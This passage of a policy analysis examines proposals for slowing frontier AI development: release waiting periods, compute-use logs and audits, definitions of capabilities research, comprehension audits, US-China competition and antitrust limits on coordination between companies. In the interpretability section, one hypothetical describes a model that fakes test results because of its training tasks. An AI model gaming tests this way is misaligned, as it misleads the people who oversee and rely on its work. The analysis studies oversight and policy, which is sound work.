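The rule would work like a waiting period that ends on the day of release. If a model is normally released 60 days after training and doubles the speed of research, the developer would lose 30 days. If it released the model after a week, it would lose three and a half days. Patel's amendment, which adds 90 days after release, would raise the loss in the 60-day example to 75 days, as long as the next model took more than 150 days to build.

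The developer therefore controls much of the delay and can shorten it by testing less before release, which is the opposite of what supporters of a waiting period want. Equal access alone also sets no minimum time between generations. If a company released a new model every week, its researchers could use a new one every week, and the self-improvement loop could run in public almost as fast as it would in private.

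The rule would most affect a developer that kept its strongest models to itself. Such a company could otherwise spend months using one private model to build the next while the public had only older ones. Under the rule, it would have to release each model or stop using it for research. If the company judged a model too dangerous to release, the ban would last until it found a way to release the model safely, which could take much longer than 60 or 90 days.

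Equal access might also weaken the motive to build better research models, as critics said it did for telephone networks. A developer gains less from a model that speeds up AI research if its rivals can use it on the same day. It would still earn money from selling the model, so the motive would not disappear. Those rivals could also speed up even if the leader slowed down, as under Howard's proposal.

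A developer could prevent this by making the public model refuse to help with frontier AI research. Under strict equivalence, its own researchers would get the same refusals, so nobody could use the model for capabilities research as long as the refusals worked. Patel's version would lift the refusals for the developer alone after 90 days, which would preserve a delay but give up equal access.

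## Telling capabilities research from other work, and checking it

To enforce a waiting period that bars a model from capabilities research, an auditor has to know which model took part in each job inside the company and whether that job was capabilities research. Good records can show which model was running, but whether the job was capabilities research depends on the definition, and people who have tried to write one define it differently.

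### A log of every job

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a detailed system for disclosing compute use. A developer would keep a database accounting for every hour of chip time it uses. For an experiment or a training run, it would record the person responsible, the chips, the time, the code and the datasets. When a model answers requests from customers or staff, the developer would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output later went into training. It would also keep the transcript, except where it has agreed not to store the user's data.

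Suppose a researcher asks a new model to plan an experiment, and the model writes the code and starts a run on 500 chips. The log then has one entry for the run and one for the AI agent that started it. The run's entry doesn't name the model that planned it, but it has a pointer to the agent's entry, which names the model and points back to the run. An auditor can follow the pointers to see that the new model did the work. If the researcher instead reads the model's advice and starts the run personally, there is no pointer, and the auditor has to find the connection in the transcript.

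The company then converts all its chip time into a common unit, because an hour on the newest chip does more work than an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and people label each job as capabilities work or not. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of computing power and serving customers takes 19 percent. Another 7 percent is idle, 4 percent runs misuse filters, and 4 percent goes to research with little effect on capabilities. The last 2 percent serves customers but produces data that the company later trains on, so it also counts towards capabilities.

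The company would publish these totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing power it used.

The chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one disguised project depends on how much computing power such projects use. If they use a tenth of the computing power in the non-capabilities group, the chance is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96 percent. If they use only 2 percent, the chance is 45 percent in one report but 97 percent over six reports, which would take about three months. Recognising a disguised project is harder than sampling one, because readers would have only the company's short description.

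A third party would verify each report. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures or under a dedicated regulation. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves if they could be liable for a false report.

The scheme's two main weaknesses are that a company could do capabilities research on outside computers that the log does not cover, and that it could label the research as something else. Dean and Larsen warn that both can happen without deliberate deception, and recommend that the company state in each report that it does neither. That is a stronger commitment than the Volcker Rule requires from a bank's chief executive, who attests only that the bank has reasonable compliance processes.

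Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would work against a company under strong pressure to evade it. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then, though they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. How much this error matters depends on what the 6 percent is measured against. If it is 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities research could really be using 21 percent. By Greenblatt's formula, its search for better methods would then be about 16 percent faster than if its report were accurate. If it is 6 percent of the reported figure, the true share could be just under 16 percent, and the difference would hardly matter.

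### Why a waiting period needs the same logs

A compute cap obviously requires a record of computing power. A waiting period might seem to need only a list of who may use the new model, but Lifland argues that an auditor would have to check much more:

- No internal job may run a restricted model.
- The auditor must be able to tell internal jobs from customers' jobs, since customers may already be using the new model.
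- Nobody outside may use the model for AI research and pass the results back to the company, and the company may not use another developer's public model for its own AI research.
- The log must account for all the company's chips.

Amodei's version would be harder to check than the one Lifland describes because it permits other internal uses. An auditor who found the new model in an internal job would still have to determine what the job was for.

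A waiting period also needs more precise records than a cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, treat work that uses very little computing power as negligible, which is reasonable for a cap because small jobs barely change the total. But planning an experiment with a model may take far fewer chips than running it. A company could obey a 15 percent cap almost perfectly while its newest model gave advice on every project. Even a small error in the compute total could therefore hide much of the help that a waiting period is meant to prevent.

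Some of this information is already becoming public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents. A regulator could tell from these figures that AI was taking over research, but checking compliance with a waiting period requires records of individual jobs.

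### Work with two uses

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also serves another purpose. An auditor therefore does not have to decide which purpose mattered more, as bank examiners often did under the Volcker Rule. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use exempt work to make large gains in capability.

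**Interpretability research** studies what happens inside a model as it works. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team increasingly uses it to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, catch problems during training and predict how training will affect a model. Suppose the team discovers that a model fakes test results because of one batch of training tasks, and the company removes the batch. The next model may be more honest and also better at programming, because training no longer rewards fake solutions. Anthropic's waiting period covers research "aimed at" improving capabilities, so it would probably exempt this project, but Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research.

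**An evaluation set** is a collection of tasks for measuring what a model can do. If a computer can score the answers, a developer can also train a model on the tasks by rewarding it when it succeeds. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) reports that some data companies sell tasks in automated AI research, and argues for building more benchmarks in safety research so that AI improves at that too. One suggested type of task is post-training a small model, a skill that capabilities researchers also need, so a safety benchmark could help to train a model that is better at capabilities research. The log lists the datasets in each training run, so an auditor could see when a company started to train on a set that it had previously used only for testing.

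Customers pay for **a coding tool** such as Claude Code, but Anthropic's engineers also use it to build models. Running the tool for customers counts as serving them, but work to improve it would usually count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's definition, because a better tool also speeds up the company's own researchers. Westover and Sheffield would exempt "narrow product development", partly because outside access spreads power and information about what models can do. A tool for writing almost any program is probably too general to qualify, unlike a feature that formats invoices.

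A developer can train a permitted model on **the outputs of a barred model**, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists distillation among the methods that modern AI development relies on heavily. Suppose a developer must keep its new model out of research for 60 days but may sell access to it. By training last year's model on the new model's answers to customers, the developer could have an assistant nearly as good as the new one before the 60 days were over.

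Dean and Larsen's log would record whether a model's output was used in training, and they would count the computing power that produced such output as capabilities work. The AI Futures Project goes further and would require companies under its compute rules to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. A waiting period could also treat the retrained model as a new one. Wang's scheme of filing a hash for each checkpoint would make retraining easy to detect, because any further training changes the hash. Amodei's proposal would be less reliable, since it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a copy slightly weaker than the new model might not qualify.

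### What the broad definition costs

Counting mixed work as capabilities research makes the rule harder to evade, but it also restricts safety research. Under a 15 percent cap, a safety project that also made models more capable would compete for chips with projects meant only to do that. A company racing its competitors would have a reason to cut the safety project first. Under a waiting period, the same definition would keep safety researchers from using the newest model whenever their work might also improve it.

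Westover and Sheffield would accept restricting some work that does not speed up AI, because they think exempting work that does would be much worse. They also want a definition that lets reasonable experts agree on how to classify a project, even if those experts disagree about how useful it is for capabilities. The simplest definition that meets both standards would cover everything an AI company does. They would exempt narrow safety work so that companies could use their remaining computing power to improve safety, but suggest dropping the exemption if it proved too hard to apply.

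The AI Futures Project would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay for all of it and give its discoveries to its competitors. An auditor would mostly have to check whether the company had published the work, rather than judge the work's purpose.

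The drawback is that companies would avoid using their most valuable methods in research they had to publish, so they might learn less about their real models from the safety work. The group would therefore start with a requirement of around 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Researchers could ask an auditor for permission to withhold particular details. If the arrangement produced safety progress without much capabilities progress, the requirement could rise to about 25 percent.

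Another option is to measure the models instead of classifying the work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text after its first phase of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. One is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much better at AI research without changing its loss. A limit on which models a company may build also does not show which of them it uses for research.

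### What AI researchers thought of red lines

Many of these difficulties came up when Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers. The interviewers asked about red lines, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if a company crosses them. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters expected them to be hard to apply.

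The first problem was how to specify the limit. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A limit of 90 percent on a benchmark, for example, is easy to check, but a model could exceed it and still be unable to run a research project. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but there is no agreed way to measure it.

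Participants also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. A researcher at a frontier company called getting people to verify that they were following such rules "a nightmare". Some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or surveillance that nobody could justify. Others worried that a limit would come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. A former frontier researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", since a crude rule is at least easy to see and understand.

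A fixed waiting period avoids some of these objections, because nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous. But the doubts about enforcement and the problem of defining capabilities research still apply in full.

Almost all participants favoured more transparency, and five clearly preferred it to fixed limits. They most often suggested mandatory reports on the automation of AI research, more information about internal deployment, and continued human oversight. The need for such information may grow, since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve models that are good at coding or research for internal or government use.

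The interviews are better evidence of what researchers argue than of how many hold each view. The team invited 182 people, did not choose them at random, and used an AI model to sort participants' answers into categories. The totals also depend on the method of counting. According to the study's summary, 20 participants considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, count 14 in one of the study's charts who ranked it as a serious or primary risk.

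### Evaluators and whistleblowers

An evaluator working inside a company could learn things that a log leaves out, such as by asking a researcher why a project exists or hearing colleagues discuss an experiment that was never logged. The AI Futures Project describes several levels of access for auditors, from reading public documents to working inside the company or measuring its chip use directly. It also suggests using AI to help with audits, since a company could wipe the AI's memory afterwards to protect its secrets.

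Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI "towards embedded evaluations". IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to be able to place government staff inside frontier companies. A legal right of access would matter because a company can limit what invited evaluators examine.

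Whistleblowers could reveal a breach that the company hides from its evaluators. SB 53 protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or violate the law. An employee who reported a breach of a voluntary waiting period might not qualify. If the company had written the wait into its SB 53 framework, breaking it would violate the law, and the employee would have a much stronger claim to protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection for reports of legal violations and dangers to public safety.

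The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with potential whistleblowers could be enough to verify how a company uses its chips if the government imposed harsh penalties for cheating, though it would prefer to have auditors too. A secret research programme at a frontier company has so far needed many engineers, any of whom might report it. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people need to know, so whistleblowing will become a less reliable check when a breach would matter most.

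### Testing whether people understand the work

A law could require a person to approve each step of AI-run research, but people can approve work they barely understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor chooses a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible for it, as in a doctoral oral exam. Those people may not use AI to answer.

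Between them, the team must thoroughly understand the design of the work, how the code behaves and how they carried out the work. They need good familiarity with the findings and analysis, but they do not have to explain the model's behavior at a level nobody in the industry has reached.

If the team fails, it must stop developing that work until it fixes the problem, and the company must hold back any release that depends on the work until then. The team can appeal. After repeated failures, the unit's permission to release anything would be suspended, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

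Some evidence suggests that people's understanding of the work is slipping. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects and found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers understood less, since good automatic tests can reduce the need for comments.

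The audits would cover only a sample of projects, which keeps the cost down but lets some poorly understood work through. Auditors would need to be experts, and two of them might grade the same answers differently. Comprehension audits also would not enforce a waiting period, because a team that used a barred model could still pass if it understood the result. But a company whose models produced research faster than its staff could learn to explain it would risk having to stop, whichever model had done the work.

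## Competitors, China and antitrust law

Even a perfectly enforced rule slows only the companies it covers. Suppose that without the rule, company A, the American leader, would reach some dangerous capability in month 24, its American rival B in month 27, and a Chinese company C in month 33. The table shows which company would reach it first if the rule delayed each company it covered by 4 months or by 12, roughly the delays caused by two-month and nine-month waits in the earlier example.

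| Companies covered | First to arrive, 4-month delay | First to arrive, 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, month 24 | A, month 24 |
| A only | B, month 27 | B, month 27 |
| A and B | A, month 28 | C, month 33 |
| All three | A, month 28 | A, month 36 |

If the rule covers only A, the overall delay is at most three months, however strict the rule is, and B takes the lead. If it covers both American companies, the mild version causes the full four-month delay and A stays ahead. The strict version causes a delay of only nine months instead of twelve, and the Chinese company takes the lead. If the rule covers everyone, it causes the full delay and the order stays the same.

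The example assumes that companies not covered by the rule keep their old pace. They might speed up if researchers and investors left the restricted companies for them, or slow down if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders.

### Is any lost lead dangerous?

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown in AI at a public event on 8 September 2026. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted the remark but urged the administration to discuss the pace of AI with China.

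Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Amodei gives two reasons in a passage of the September essay quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control of AI that American companies are trying to prevent. If they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but argues that "a Chinese lead" is too vague to show a danger. A better model matters if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack on weapons systems that the victim cannot detect. Building drones takes minerals, factories and engineers as well as a good model. Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Bauschard adds that a large American lead is also risky. If Beijing believed that American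 companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

A month's lead matters more when the loop runs faster. In the earlier five-generation example, the last generation takes about three weeks without a rule, so a company one month behind would be more than a generation behind. This is the best support for Bessent's view. But this argument depends on the same rapid self-improvement that makes people want to slow down, and a leading company that lost control of its models would gain little from being first.

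### Limits at home and controls on chips

Amodei concludes that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. This matches the third row of the table. A longer slowdown would require a wider lead, so Amodei combines limits on American developers with restrictions on what China can buy or copy. According to Quartz (2026), he called in July for tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation of American models. Mowshowitz reports that the November essay backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

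Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Anthropic has argued that the two aims are compatible, because it expects safety talks to be most likely to succeed if America defends its advantage in computing power. However, Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

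A waiting period on its own could help Chinese developers in one respect, since they could use a newly released American model for AI research while its makers waited. Customer restrictions like those Anthropic introduced in June would prevent this only if they worked against people trying to evade them.

### The nine-to-one argument

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has a large enough lead over China to slow down. American developers are only a few months ahead in research, but the country has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. Parrack considers the lead in computing power more important and thinks it would take China years to close. He assumes that the United States would limit the computing power used for research and keep deploying AI widely.

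More chips let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast (close to the square root of 3.5) if both companies' models were equally capable. The American company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for customers, safety and security.

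The United States has a larger advantage in deployment than in research, because running AI workers takes less coordination. Even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. Suppose China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9. If China used 0.5 units for research and American companies together used the same amount, China would have 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. Parrack thinks the United States could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

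Parrack also doubts that a slowdown would delay the United States much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that. A slowdown would also give companies time to protect themselves against espionage. A lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the model weights, and the companies are not on course to prevent this. The espionage argument is the stronger of the two, since nobody knows how many of OpenAI's setbacks a slower pace would have prevented.

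One of the three objections the paper takes up is that the United States could lose its lead by accident. Parrack's argument about chips suggests that American companies could regain the lead by raising their research spending to twice China's. By the square-root rule, this would make their research about 1.4 times as fast as China's. But catching up would take time, and might come too late if recursive self-improvement was already moving quickly in China.

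Another objection is that China could pool its chips in one project while American companies remained separate. An American company with a quarter of US computing power would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, and its research would be about 1.5 times as fast as China's. A company with only a tenth would have slightly less computing power than the Chinese project. In that case, the United States might need to let its companies work together, which raises the antitrust problem discussed below.

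The last objection, that export controls might fail, threatens the whole argument. If China's computing power doubled relative to America's, the company-level advantage would fall from 3.5 times to 1.75, and the advantage in research speed from 1.9 times to 1.3. The starting figure is also uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put America's share of computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a little over six to one.

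Parrack's case is more persuasive for a short waiting period than for a long one. If Chinese models are several months behind, a 60-day-old American model is still better than the best Chinese one, so American researchers would have both the better model and more chips. With a nine-month waiting period, the best model they were allowed to use could be worse than the one Chinese researchers were using, and their advantage in chips would have to make up for it.

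### How far China would slow down too

The AI Futures Project argues that limits on American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from, and worse models and methods to steal. *America First* makes a similar case about open models, whose weights anyone can download. It cites the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what drives progress at Moonshot, a Chinese developer, and says it is very plausible that slowing American capabilities would slow open models elsewhere.

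In the earlier example, if Chinese progress slips by half as much as American progress, a 12-month American delay moves company C from month 33 to month 39. Company A still arrives first, in month 36, so the world gets the full 12 months of delay. In general, if the lead is *G* months and a share *s* of any American delay passes on to China, American companies can slow down by *G* / (1 − *s*) months before they lose the lead. With a nine-month lead and *s* equal to one half, they can slow down by 18 months.

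Stopping distillation and theft would deprive China of a source of progress, so the American lead would grow. But China's remaining progress would depend less on American work, so an American slowdown would hold it back less. Amodei's combination of domestic limits and a crackdown on copying therefore relies on a large lead, while the AI Futures Project's argument relies partly on China continuing to copy.

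Lifland thinks neither is enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. To get five years from a nine-month lead, *s* would have to be 85 percent. Lifland therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and criticises Amodei for rarely mentioning one. Lifland favours an immediate pause, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China.

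The group's proposal for such an agreement would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries advanced slowly, and AI companies would be open about everything except their model weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would go further and require an outright halt.

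The employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter asked only for the tools for a slowdown and left open whether or when to use them. IFP proposes that American officials start by using the existing dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic rules may have to come first and expand into an agreement later.

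### Starting because the other side might

People often describe this situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing although both would prefer that neither did. Conitzer (2026) shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this is true only under certain assumptions. In Conitzer's game, two companies or countries each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1 but causes an expected damage of *r* to each player, including itself.

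If the risks add up, two loops cause damage of 2*r* to each player. Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. A second loop then adds no risk, because if self-improvement ends in disaster, one loop is enough to cause it. The table gives the result for one player.

| Assumption | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
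|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, *r* = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Risks add up, *r* = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Second loop adds no risk, *r* = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When the risks add together, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the rival does. If *r* is 0.25, both players start and both are better off. If *r* is 0.75, both still start, but each ends up with −0.5 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is 1.5, starting lowers a player's own result, so neither has a reason to start, even if the other does.

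The last row is different because the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, starting lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −0.5. If the rival starts, the damage will happen anyway, and joining in raises the payoff from −1.5 to −0.5. Conitzer compares the players to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if the other tenant is already burning candles, giving them up will not save the house.

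Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. At *r* = 1.5, a player should follow a rival who has started if the second loop would add less than two-thirds as much damage as the first. Conitzer suggests that companies could end up in this position by habit, because each expects the others to push ahead as they did when the risks were small.

The game leaves out Bessent's fear of falling behind, which can be added by subtracting a further 1 from a player's payoff when only the rival starts. In the third row, holding back while the rival starts would then give −2.5, worse than the −2 from joining in, so a player who would never have started first now has a reason to follow.

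The remedy depends on the case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would gain by breaking a promise even if the other kept it, so an agreement needs penalties. If each player would hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, reliable monitoring could be enough, and the letter's verification tools would be especially useful. If *r* is low, a player would see no reason to slow down. Much of the disagreement over China may be about the size of *r*.

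### Why the companies cannot simply agree

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google under this law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the companies made an illegal agreement largely in public on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and the leaders of the other three companies responded in support. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable, and they want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

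The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed on something. Competitors may each decide to slow down, and may say so publicly, without having made a deal. Anthropic's 14-day wait is easier to defend because the company adopted it alone and did not make it conditional on what others did.

Amodei anticipated this problem in his September essay, which asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before beginning. A year earlier, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when the benefits were clear.

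Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than the conversations Amodei had mentioned. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

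The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

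These routes suit some kinds of cooperation better than others. Companies that share a test for sabotage can still compete on everything else, but an agreement not to use a new model for research for 60 days limits competition directly. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that the law lets agencies weigh harm to competition against safety, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe, and AI companies would have to make a very similar argument to defend a joint slowdown.

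A business review letter would not solve this either, because it states only what the department intends to do. Subscribers could still sue.

A statute avoids the antitrust problem because the companies no longer have to agree with one another. The law would require each company to wait and penalize any that did not. The companies could still ask Congress for such a law. The subscribers do not object to that, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation outright, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

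To keep this advantage, Congress or an agency would have to set the terms. If a law only told developers to agree on a waiting period, they would again be competitors negotiating how fast to compete, and would probably need the exemption that most of the Chamber's experts opposed. Amodei's proposal avoids this by letting an agency lengthen the wait. A statute would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Otherwise, a single American holdout close behind the leader could cancel most of the delay.
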